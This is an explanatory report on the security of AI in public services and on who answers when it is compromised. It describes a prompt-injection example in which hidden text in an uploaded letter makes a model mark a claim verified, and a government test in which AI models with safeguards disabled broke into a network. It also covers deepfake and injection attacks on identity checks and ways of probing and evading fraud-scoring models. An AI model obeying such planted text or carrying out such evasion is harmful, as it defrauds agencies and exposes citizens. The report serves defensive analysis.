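# Security of AI in public services, and who is accountable when it is compromised

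## AI in public services and what it means to compromise it

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to check people's identities, flag claims that look fraudulent, answer citizens' questions and, in a few places, carry out steps in a case that officials used to do by hand. Such a system is secure if it keeps working as the public body intended even when someone tries to make it do otherwise. Accountability means that when security fails, a person or organisation must explain the failure to someone with the power to judge it. The two are connected because an agency that doesn't know how an intruder tampered with its system can't tell a citizen or a court who should answer for it.

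### Four kinds of system

The products vary a great deal, but most fall into four kinds according to their inputs and outputs.

An identity check takes in a face, a voice or a document and returns a match or a refusal. For example, the phone app for GOV.UK One Login, the UK government's shared sign-in for its services, can scan a user's photo identity document and face and compare the two. A risk-scoring system takes in a claim and whatever records the agency holds, and returns a number or a flag. In its annual accounts, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has described a machine-learning model that flags suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for staff to review. A flag alone does not cause a refusal, but it does affect which claimants have to wait.

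An assistant takes a question and returns text. GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world's first government AI agent* lists Estonia, Singapore and the UK among the countries whose government platforms have one. Ukraine's assistant, Diia.AI, gives guidance on more than 150 services on the national portal, according to *A global case study from Google* by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine.

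Diia.AI is also the clearest example of an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out steps itself using tools, accounts and data. The OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026) describes how a citizen asks for an income certificate in the chat and receives it in their personal account. In May 2026 the ministry put the agent into its phone app and added residency certificates and the payment of traffic fines (*Diia.AI on mobile*, 2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used Diia.AI, but it had issued only a little over 6,000 certificates. That is about three certificates for every hundred users, so until then it was probably used mostly to answer questions.

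Officials can also use agents. In late 2025, Riverside County in California was developing one to help caseworkers enrol residents in benefit programmes, according to Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the 'human relationship'* (2025).

One product can therefore be an assistant in one sentence and an agent in the next. The difference matters a lot for security, because a person may or may not act on a bad answer from a manipulated assistant, but a manipulated agent may already have issued the document.

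### What counts as a compromise

Computer security has long described harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owner intended, and availability means that the system works when people need it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide that grew out of work at Japan's AI Safety Institute, uses these properties to define AI security as the protection of AI systems from malicious actions aimed at any of the three.

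An AI system is compromised when an insider or outsider makes it disclose, decide or do something its operator did not authorise, or stops it working. Every kind of system used in public services can be compromised in each of these ways.

| System | It discloses | It decides or does the wrong thing | It stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Stored face images leak | A false face passes as the account holder | Genuine users cannot sign in |
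| Risk score | An outsider reconstructs the scoring model | False claims score as safe | Claims pile up without a score |
| Assistant | A chat reveals another person's details | Planted text produces false advice | A flood of costly queries takes it offline |
| Agent | Case files go to an outsider | It pays a refund that nobody approved | The agency has to switch it off |

A single attack can fall under all the columns. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), a guide for public bodies from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an invented example. A tax authority uses agents to sort cases, apply rules and take follow-up actions across its filing systems. A criminal exploits a flaw in the platform that coordinates the agents. The agents then bypass the fraud checks, switch off warning flags and trigger refunds in bulk, and the criminal uses their connections to other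 systems to copy taxpayers' data. Investigation and recovery then disrupt the authority's work. Kiribuchi and colleagues sort the known attacks into eleven types by technique rather than by the attacker's aim, partly because of this overlap. They point out that the same attack can appear under two headings in the classification by the US standards body NIST, which sorts by aim.

The attacker may be an employee. In another of the Irish scenarios, a disgruntled employee at an electricity grid operator alters past consumption data, so that an AI tool forecasts demand wrongly and sends power to the wrong places. NCSC-IE also treats staff who use AI tools without approval as an insider threat, even if they mean no harm, and nearly all of the twelve people who answered its survey of Irish public bodies were worried about this.

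### Error, fraud and manipulation

Many problems with public AI systems are not compromises. An honest error is a wrong output that nobody intended. Fraud is dishonestly obtaining money or another benefit by deception. Manipulation here means steering a system towards a preferred result without breaking any rule.

You can usually tell which of these has happened by asking whether somebody intended the wrong result and whether the system did the job its operator had given it. Three short cases show how well this works.

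If a council's chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal and nobody has interfered with it, that is an error rather than a compromise. Similarly, in 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, suspended its chatbot Tessa after a move to generative AI led it to produce harmful dieting advice. NCSC-IE attributes the incident to too little testing and risk assessment around the update. The case reasonably appears in a cyber security document, because poor testing also lets attacks through, but there was no intruder. The tenant misses the deadline whether the cause is an error or an attack, and so needs a remedy that does not depend on proving an attack.

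If a claimant tells a benefits system that he lives alone when he does not, the system correctly applies the rule for single people and pays him too much. He has committed fraud, but the system is sound. Australia's government considers the offence the same whether or not software handles the claim. Its fraud-control framework and the relevant criminal offences are technology-neutral, and the Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre's *AI and fraud prevention* states that "fraud is fraud, no matter how it is perpetrated". The same guidance adds that an agency's adoption of AI may be a big enough change to require a new fraud risk assessment.

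Forged evidence makes this case harder to classify. In Public Finance's *AI is changing the fraud risks facing public sector organisations* (2026), Daniel Sibthorpe of the advisory firm Crowe describes criminals who buy leaked personal data and use generative AI to make passports and driving licences that pass many background checks. If the software only files the passport for an official to check, the forger has deceived the official, but the software has worked as intended. If the software is meant to detect forgeries and accepts the passport, the forger has both committed fraud and compromised the system. The classification therefore depends on what the agency asked the system to check, which the agency ought to have written down before anything went wrong.

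In the third case, a claimant uploads a medical letter. The file contains a line, perhaps in white type on a white page, telling any AI system that reads it to mark the claim as verified. The language model processing the file treats the line as an instruction and marks the claim. This is a compromise by prompt injection, in which a model takes text as an instruction although it comes from someone with no authority to instruct it. Prompt injection works because models cannot reliably separate legitimate instructions from malicious content in the data they process, a weakness that NCSC-IE calls fundamental.

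The third case shows most clearly that compromise and fraud are independent. Even if the letter is genuine and the claimant is entitled to the money, the system has done something its operator never authorised. The claimant may not be the attacker either, since he may have used a template from a website that already contained the hidden line.

Manipulation is the least clearly defined of these categories. Tom Pepper, a partner at Avella Security and security lead at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Public Finance of the risk that attackers will probe how an AI system works and then shape their submissions to avoid detection. If the submissions are false, this is better-targeted fraud. But a contractor might learn that invoices for round sums attract checks, and bill honestly in uneven sums instead. The agency could change its model, but it would have nothing to prosecute because every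 statement is true. Someone who submits enough test cases may also reconstruct a model that the agency kept secret, which is a loss of confidentiality whatever they do with the model.

### Who is involved and who answers

This report refers repeatedly to six parties. The deploying body is the public authority that uses the system in a service. The supplier sells, hosts or integrates the system, and the model developer trained the underlying model. The official works with the output or approves it, and the citizen is affected by the result. The attacker may be any of these or an outsider.

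One organisation sometimes has more than one role. Ukraine's ministry built Diia.AI on Google's Gemini Flash model and also runs it. Riverside County's Children and Families Commission is working with Nava, a public benefit corporation, and Amplifi, a non-profit. In the Irish tax scenario, the authority combines a commercial model rented from OpenAI with a coordinating platform and a piece of open-source software. The intruder gets in through the platform, so a complaint to OpenAI would probably achieve nothing. The maintainers of the open-source software may have no contract with the authority.

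When AI in a public service is compromised, people ask who is responsible, and they can mean at least three things. Responsibility, in the narrow sense, is having a task, such as patching the platform or approving refunds above a certain sum. Accountability comes afterwards. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, an apology in a press release is not accountability, because nobody can question the actor and the actor faces no consequences for a poor explanation. Liability is narrower still, a legal obligation to pay for harm or repair it.

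Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame often fall on different people. The engineer who failed to install a patch was responsible but may never have to answer for it in public. The head of the tax authority has to account to parliament for software that somebody else wrote, but will not normally have to pay compensation personally. The authority may owe a taxpayer money even if it cannot recover the sum from its supplier. The attacker is clearly to blame but often cannot be brought to justice, which is why it matters so much who else is responsible, accountable or liable.

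Much of this is also true of banks and retailers, but citizens cannot take their business elsewhere. A customer who distrusts a bank's face check can change banks, while a claimant has only one benefits office. A company can also leave a market if its model fails, whereas a tax authority with a bad model has to go on collecting tax. According to NCSC-IE, the US property firm Zillow closed its home-buying business in 2021 after a pricing model overvalued houses and cost it around $300 million.

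People also give agencies their income, health records and family circumstances because the law or their own need requires it, so they could not have avoided a leak by being more careful. Because the money is public, when a hijacked AI agent pays out false refunds, the loss falls on taxpayers who had no dealings with the system, and auditors and parliaments have to ask about it on their behalf.

### The price of a skilled attack

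Until recently, many public bodies were partly protected because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. That protection is weakening quickly. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a test of three OpenAI models as attackers on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy was built without a deliberate weak path for the models to find.

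GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all eleven that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. According to Constantin, the median successful run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April the institute had reported the first model to get through a much easier test, on a small and weakly defended network.

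Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse such work. The network had automated controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test could not measure whether the models would have escaped notice. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but in effect began as an intruder who already has a foothold, such as one infected laptop. The network was also smaller than most real ones, with no cloud systems or users, so there was less to search but there were also fewer ways in.

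The result is therefore weak evidence about breaking into a ministry from outside while a competent security team is monitoring it. It is much stronger evidence about what an intruder can do after someone opens a malicious attachment at an agency that doesn't monitor its network at night. Once inside, an intruder may reach the models, data stores and agent accounts that the public service runs on, and may not need to fool the AI. An attempt costs a few hundred dollars, which is low enough to make a small council's benefits system worth attacking.

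Only someone who can get past the safeguards, or who has an equally capable model without them, can get that price. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

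## Deceiving identity checks with false faces, voices and documents

A thief can steal a pensioner's money without breaking into a ministry's network if the ministry's identity check accepts the thief as the pensioner. Many agencies now run that check remotely, judging a face and a document from images that the user's own phone or computer sends. They can't tilt the passport under a lamp, as an official at a counter could, and the attacker controls the device that sends the images.

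### The steps of a remote check

The user begins by photographing a passport or driving licence, and some apps also read the chip in a passport. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, the US guidelines for services that establish who someone is, tells those services to capture the document live and check that it is physically present. If users can upload a file instead, they can edit it first.

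Software then checks whether the document is genuine by looking for flaws in the layout and security features and comparing any barcode or machine-readable strip with the printed text. The comparison can catch a forger who changed the printed name but not the barcode. A passport chip is much harder to fake because the issuing state has signed its data cryptographically.

Next the user takes a selfie, and face-matching software scores how closely it resembles the portrait on the document. A high score shows only that the two pictures are of the same person, so a thief could pass this check with a good photo of the victim. The service therefore also tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Engineers call this presentation attack detection, but it is more widely known as liveness detection. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard,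 Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active tests, in which the user has to blink or move their head, from passive ones, which analyse the image without asking the user to do anything.

Each step of an identity check stops a different kind of fraud. Someone who puts their own photo on a forged licence in the victim's name will pass the face match and the liveness check, so only the document check, or a comparison with official records, can stop them, however good the face matcher is. Someone who has the victim's real licence will pass the document check but has to imitate the victim's face to pass the face match.

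### In front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows something false to a genuine camera, such as a printed photo, a video on a tablet, a mask or a forged card. In a camera injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds video straight into the check. According to *Virtual camera detection* (2025), attackers usually make the video with face-swapping software and deliver it through a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a real camera. Attackers can inject a picture of a document the same way. NIST warns that live video interviews with a human examiner are vulnerable too.

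A test built for presentation attacks checks for the traces that physical fakes leave, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, the glare of a screen or the texture of a mask. Injected video may have none of these. Asking the user to blink may not help, since face-swapping software can put the victim's face on an attacker who blinks when told to. According to NIST, liveness tests still make injection harder, because the forged video has to look alive as well as reach the server, but they cannot catch every case.

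Presentation attacks and injection attacks are covered by separate standards, which a buyer can easily miss. ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, does the same for injection, and the European standards body ETSI requires independent tests against it when providers of trust services, such as electronic signatures, verify their customers. The US guidelines, from NIST, are looser on injection. They set a maximum success rate for presentation attacks but not for injected media. A provider must test its detector on the forgeries available, record how many it missed and tell any agency that asks. An agency that doesn't ask may not learn that the detector is weak until attackers start taking over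 accounts.

### Brazil's gov.br accounts and the Centrelink voice test

On 13 May 2025 Brazil's Federal Police launched Operation Face Off against a group that had broken into accounts on gov.br, the shared sign-in for the country's government services. *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* (Souza Júnior, 2025), a newspaper column by a cyber security consultant, reports that the group used deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks to break into about 3,000 accounts, and mentions diverted benefits. A blog post by Brownpipe adds that the group took full control of its victims' profiles, gaining access to public services and personal information, and that police served five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants.

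A column and a blog post are weak evidence of what the group stole, but both report that it defeated face checks by simulating other people's features. A mask is a presentation attack. A deepfake is a presentation attack if the attacker plays it to the camera and an injection attack if the attacker feeds it directly into the software, so a defence against only one kind might not have stopped the group. The shared sign-in made each success more valuable, because an impostor accepted by one part of government could be paid a benefit by another. The selfie on file is also poor evidence of who held the phone, and Brazilian courts have had to rule on selfies as proof.

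Voice checks can be deceived in the same way. In 2023 a Guardian Australia reporter cloned their own voice from four minutes of audio and used it, with their customer reference number, to get into their own account with Centrelink, Australia's benefits service. This single case doesn't show how often the attack would have worked on other accounts, but it does show that a voice was no longer a secret, at least for anyone with a few minutes of recorded speech online. Telephone checks also have a weakness that camera checks lack, because the agency receives only sound and may be unable to tell a recording played into the handset from one fed directly into the line.

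### What the error rates measure

Every step can fail by letting in an impostor or by turning away the right person. The limits in this table come from NIST, except the one for genuine users, a benchmark that Howard and colleagues took from earlier US government tests.

| Rate | What goes wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| False match | The software judges two different people to be the same | 1 in 10,000 |
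| False non-match | The software fails to recognise the same person | 1 in 100 |
| Attacks accepted | A mask, photo or replayed video passes as a live person | Under 7 in 100 |
| Genuine users rejected | The liveness test takes a real person for a fake | Under 3 in 100 |
| Forged documents accepted | A fake licence passes | 10 in 100 |
| Genuine documents rejected | A real licence fails | 10 in 100 |

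These percentages are hard to compare because they apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose a national service faces 100,000 attacks a year and has 10 million genuine users. If 2% of the attacks succeed, attackers get into 2,000 accounts. If the service rejects 5% of its genuine users, it shuts out 500,000 people, or 250 for every compromised account. A stricter setting that halved the successful attacks and doubled the rejections would protect 1,000 more accounts and shut out another 500,000 people.

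Retries change both figures. An attacker who gets through 2% of the time has about an even chance of success after 35 tries if each try is independent, so limiting attempts may help as much as a better detector. For genuine users, a second try would cut the 500,000 to 25,000 if failures were random. But many are not, because someone with an unsuitable phone in a dark room will probably fail again.

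Errors also accumulate across steps. A service that only just meets NIST's limits for document checks and face matching passes 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, of genuine applicants on the first try. In the example, more than a million people fail, not counting errors in the liveness test.

### The US government's tests

The most detailed public measurements come from the Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tests commercial products with paid volunteers at a site in Maryland. It first ran the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, then the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025.

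Document checks were the weakest step. In the first series, 12 systems examined 1,000 real and 1,000 fake identity cards issued by US states. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, a trade publication article, reports that DHS did not publish the detailed results but recommended buying only systems with error rates below 10%, a figure NIST adopted. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives figures for the seven systems in the 2025 rally, which were tested on fakes supplied through a DHS forensic laboratory. One system did well both at accepting genuine documents and at rejecting fakes. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. A third system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of the fakes, so a fake was more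 likely to pass than a genuine document.

Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) states that nearly half the systems did no better than chance on more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Microblink sells document checks and benefits if its field looks bad, but the poor results don't depend on its account. The number of states is uncertain because the trade report mentions documents only from Maryland and California.

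Face matching did much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the test involved 1,632 volunteers and 16 systems. Ten systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, although three failed to recognise more than half of the genuine users. The same article reports that, on the median system, impostors who resembled their target demographically got through 11 times as often, which matters for anyone relying on the 1 in 10,000 limit. A criminal with many stolen licences can choose the ones whose owners they resemble. Even so, a risk of 11 in 10,000 is small compared with that of a document check that passes one fake in ten.

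Liveness detection results vary widely from one product to another. In the first series of tests, about 660 people took part and testers carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, Biometric Update reported, while one system let through 88% of the printouts and screens. Active tests wrongly rejected 20% of users aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of those aged 18 to 45.

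For the 2025 rally, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six active and 12 passive systems. Only one of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for stopping attacks. Applying three of the better results to the imaginary national service shows how much depends on the choice of product:

| System | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted | Shut out, of 10 million | Accounts lost, of 100,000 attacks |
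|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | Under 0.5% | 1.7% | Under 50,000 | 1,700 |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 4.8% | 3.3% | 480,000 | 3,300 |
| Anonymous "PAD-A 2" (active) | About 6% | 0% | About 600,000 | 0 |

The last column assumes that every fake that passes the liveness test also matches the victim's face, so it is an upper estimate for this kind of attack. A zero means the system stopped the attacks the testers tried, but a criminal may try others.

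People's homes are also darker than a laboratory. In September 2024, in DHS-funded work, Howard and colleagues had 634 volunteers take selfies on three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, with staff helping, seven of the nine rejected under 3% of users on every phone. That number fell to four when an app took the picture without staff help, and to one in near-darkness. One product rejected nobody in office light, but in near-darkness it rejected 66% of the people using an iPhone 14 and 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22.

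Howard and colleagues' statistical model predicts that a typical system which rejects 1.4% of users in office light will reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. So the 5% in the worked example is realistic, at least for people who apply in the evening. The experiment included no attacks, but they point out that an operator under pressure from frustrated users may loosen the settings, and the system then catches fewer fakes even in good light.

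DHS publishes the results under code names, so a buyer cannot tell from them which product rejected 97% of genuine licences. Vendors that did well have identified themselves. NIST partly fills this gap by requiring identity services to publish at least a summary of their own biometric test results. An agency that bought a bad product will find it harder to claim it did not know if those results were available when it signed the contract.

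All these liveness figures concern presentation attacks. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reported that DHS extended the rally to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes in September 2026. DHS also invited companies to apply in stages for tests of document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and for a scheme to share deepfake data, according to the same report. The basic method for testing documents is still the one Singal (2026) describes in *Inside DHS’s RIVR*, which uses genuine and counterfeit cards, smartphone images and independently measured error rates. DHS intends the rally to shape standards and requirements for US agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. Until the new results are out, an agency buying protection against injection will depend heavily on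 the vendor's figures.

### Defences and the people they exclude

The most direct way to counter injection is to check the device instead of the picture. NIST requires controls that raise confidence in the camera, such as detecting a virtual camera, an emulator (a program that imitates a phone) or a phone whose owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. The detector in *Virtual camera detection* ignores the video's visual content, so making a deepfake more realistic doesn't help an attacker get past it. But an attacker who learns which signs the detector looks for may be able to hide them. Such controls can also block honest people, such as someone whose laptop runs a virtual camera to blur the background in meetings.

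Device attestation goes further by having secure hardware in the phone sign a statement that the device and the app are unmodified. The service checks the signature before it accepts the video. NIST recommends either attestation or authentication of the camera itself, but does not require either. Attestation does not stop someone from pointing an unmodified phone at a mask, so the service also needs liveness detection. Attestation also excludes people whose phones are too old to support it and people who apply from a shared library computer.

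*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* proposes also checking the phone's motion sensors, on the premise that a phone moves in a characteristic way while its owner takes a selfie. Readings that show a stationary phone, or that don't match the capture, are therefore suspicious. The researchers released a dataset with stand-ins for such attacks, which they acknowledge is not a full injection test under the European specification. The check might wrongly flag people who have a tremor or need a stand to hold the phone, so it is safer to use the signal to prompt further checks than to refuse someone.

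Cryptographic credentials let services rely less on judging whether a picture is genuine. With a mobile driving licence, the licensing authority signs the holder's details and the phone stores them. The service verifies the signature and confirms that the phone holds the matching secret key. A forger cannot produce the signature, even with a perfect printer or image generator. *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that the US federal government's shared sign-in had begun to accept these licences. *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Congress, the Treasury and NIST are all pushing for cryptographic credentials.

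Checking a mobile driving licence is probably the strongest remote defence against forged documents, but attackers can target the licensing authority or the phone instead. An impostor who deceives the authority receives a genuine credential, which every service that trusts the authority will accept. Someone who steals the phone and knows the passcode may also be able to use the licence. People who don't drive, have no suitable phone or live in a state that doesn't issue mobile licences need another way to prove their identity.

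When the usual identity check fails an applicant, the alternative is usually a person. NIST calls for "trusted referees", staff trained to make a judgement about such applicants. Its list of people who may need one includes disabled and older people, homeless people, victims of identity theft and disasters, and anyone with limited access to a computer or without a bank account. Applicants can also start online and finish in person with a printed code. At the lower levels of assurance, a code sent to a postal address can help to verify them without a face check.

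The quality of this alternative largely decides who gets excluded. *APA Comments*, by the US privacy group EPIC, describes what happened when government services adopted identity checks by the company ID.me. People without camera phones or reliable internet could not reach benefits when they needed them most, and others queued for a referee after the automatic check failed. EPIC campaigns against such systems, but the measured error rates make its account plausible. Products also differ in whom they fail. Digital Government Hub's *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* summarises a study of five commercial systems, in which two treated demographic groups equitably and two performed worse for certain groups.

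An in-person visit makes mass fraud difficult, because an attacker has to send someone to each appointment and staff can look closely for a mask. It also excludes people who live far from an office or cannot travel. Examiners make mistakes with lookalikes, and some take bribes, so NIST wants their training to cover relatives and twins and requires controls against collusion. An impostor may also fail the automatic check on purpose to reach a more sympathetic person. A service that offers a referee to someone who has failed its online fraud checks must therefore give the referee a summary of what went wrong.

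Some impostors will get past these checks, and the victim may be the first to notice. NIST requires the service to notify every newly verified person at a validated address or phone number and explain how to object if they never applied. The notice won't reach the victim if the thief has already changed the address.

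## Gaming the models that score claims for fraud or eligibility

An identity check establishes who is applying, but the applicant can still lie about their rent, savings or children. Agencies receive too many claims for staff to verify every statement, so some use a model to choose which claims to check. Anyone who wants a false claim paid then has a reason to find out what makes the model flag a claim.

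### How past cases become a score

The agency starts with old claims whose outcomes it knows. It describes each claim by features, such as the claimant's age and declared rent, and labels it fraudulent or honest. Training software looks for combinations of features that were more common among the fraudulent claims, and the resulting model gives each new claim a score. The agency then sets a threshold. It might pay every claim below the threshold immediately and send the rest to an investigator, who decides whether to pay.

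The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums for people waiting for their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the model is trained on the characteristics and outcomes of past advances and estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold go to staff, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. DWP adds a random control group to these referrals and doesn't tell staff the score or whether the model made the referral.

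Officials can also set the points themselves. SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records to find benefit and tax fraud, gave points for each warning sign, and more for rarer ones. If the total fell below a fixed cut-off, it produced no report. In its ruling on SyRI, The Hague District Court (2020) quoted one example of a warning sign from the law's history: a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers multiple vehicles within a short time.

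A claimant wants to score below the threshold for fraud and above the threshold for eligibility, but the same reasoning about cheating applies to both.

### Finding the threshold

A fraudster who doesn't know the threshold can look for it by submitting varied claims. Suppose an agency investigates any claim with a declared rent above a secret figure, and the fraudster knows only that the figure lies within a range of £1,000. Each claim at the midpoint of the remaining range halves it, so ten claims locate the figure to within a pound. Real models combine many features, which makes the search longer, but the method is similar.

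Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, analyse the same problem for thieves with stolen payment cards. A thief has a limited number of cards and the bank may block each one, so every transaction is both a test of the detector and an attempt to steal. The thief has to balance learning more about the detector against using what already works. Someone claiming benefits with a list of stolen identities faces the same choice. The false claims don't need to look normal to a person, because staff see only the few that the detector flags.

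The agency's rules affect how hard it is for a fraudster to test the model. DWP lets people ask again after it declines an advance, which is fair to a claimant who made a mistake but also gives a fraudster another try. Random referrals make testing harder, because a fraudster can no longer be sure from a delay that the claim crossed the threshold.

Successful frauds also damage the next version of the model. If nobody investigates a false claim, the agency will probably record it as honest, and a model retrained on those records will give similar claims lower risk scores. This can happen without the fraudster intending it, unlike an attack that plants false training data. If investigators wrongly reject an honest claim, it becomes an example of fraud in the training data, which raises the risk scores of similar claims.

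### When faking is worth the cost

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this contest into a mathematical model. The decision-maker moves first and publishes a rule *f*. A claimant whose true features are *x* sees the rule and submits the features *x′* that maximise

*b* × *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f* is 1 for an accepted claim and 0 for a refused one, *b* is the value of the benefit, and *c* is the cost of changing *x* into *x′*. The decision-maker wants a rule that still gives the right answer for the true features after everyone has adapted to it.

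Suppose people with at least 60 points are entitled to a benefit worth £1,000, and each faked point costs £100. A claimant with 55 points can fake the missing five for £500 and come out £500 ahead, but one with 49 would have to spend £1,100 to gain £1,000. Faking is therefore profitable only for claimants less than ten points short.

If the agency raises the threshold to 70, the claimant with 55 points would have to fake 15 more and gives up. But someone with a true score of 65, who is entitled to the money, now has to fake five points or get nothing, so the higher threshold gives the right result only if entitled people cheat too.

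Faking a point also costs some people less than others. A gang with good templates might do it for £20, and could then profit from faking almost 50 points. A threshold high enough to stop the gang would exclude most honest claimants.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to design near-optimal rules when the cost of a change has a simple form, roughly a value for the new features minus a value for the old ones. On spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even with a little gaming and errors in the estimated costs. They also proved that finding the best rule for costs in general is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar limit for the more modest aim of finding a rule that no small change would improve. A supplier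 that promises a cheat-proof score should therefore have to state what it assumes about the cost of cheating.

### What evasion does to accuracy

Even without evasion, most flags can be wrong when fraud is rare. Suppose an agency receives one million claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. The second column of the table shows the results if fraudsters learn to evade half of these detections.

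| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 29% | 17% |
| Frauds missed | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| All claims classified correctly | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes, and a model that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure for a buyer to rely on. Investigators would notice more, because they now have to open six cases, up from three or four, to find one fraud.

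The agency could lower the threshold for flagging a claim so that it again catches 80% of fraudulent claims. If that doubled the wrong flags to 39,600, about 17% of flags would still be correct, but twice as many honest people would face an investigation. An agency that treats a flag as proof would wrongly accuse all of them. Michigan wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud through its automated unemployment system.

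If the agency records the missed frauds as honest claims, 6,000 of the 10,000 frauds will also have the wrong label when the model is retrained.

### Experiments on evading fraud detectors

Most fraud detectors work on tabular data, rows of figures and categories such as income, loan term and transaction amount. An attacker can't change a row as freely as the pixels of an image. For example, monthly instalments have to match the size and term of a loan, and a borrower can't edit a credit bureau's records. *CaFA* (2025) argues that a realistic test has to respect such rules and also limit the effort an attack requires.

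Ignoring these limits when testing a model can badly distort the result, as *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found with four public financial datasets. In one test on Lending Club loans, the attacker had full knowledge of the model. When the researchers generated attacks freely and then discarded the impossible records, an average of only 3.7 successful attacks remained, so a lender using this method would have thought its model was nearly immune. When the attack followed the rules from the start and changed only the fields an attacker could control, 2,832.3 succeeded, with the same limit on the size of each change.

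On a dataset of online payments, the same researchers found that building the rules into the attack method produced more workable attacks, but limiting attackers to the fields they could control suppressed the attacks. Who supplies each fact therefore matters a lot. The best defence they tested was adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data. Trimming extreme values before scoring was unreliable.

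Attackers can succeed without full knowledge of a model, which they rarely have. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports an attack that uses only the model's decisions and succeeded more than 95% of the time against every classifier tested on credit card approval data. These classifiers included XGBoost, a decision-tree method common in fraud detection.

Lunghi and colleagues gave their simulated thief a harder task. The thief knows the detector's general design and some details of the card, and can choose features such as the amount, but cannot see the model's weights or the card's past transactions. The attack learns from whether each transaction is accepted or refused, and it worked against two detection systems on three datasets. Checking a transaction against a history the thief cannot see is useful, but it did not make these detectors safe.

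*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that tabular foundation models, a newer type that comes pre-trained and makes predictions from a set of example rows, were generally easier to evade than the best conventional models. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used network-traffic data to compare deliberate attacks with random changes of the same size. When the changes were large, the deliberate attack evaded XGBoost, a conventional model, 64.7% of the time, while random changes evaded it 26.1% of the time. Against a foundation model called TabICL, random changes worked almost as well as the deliberate attack.

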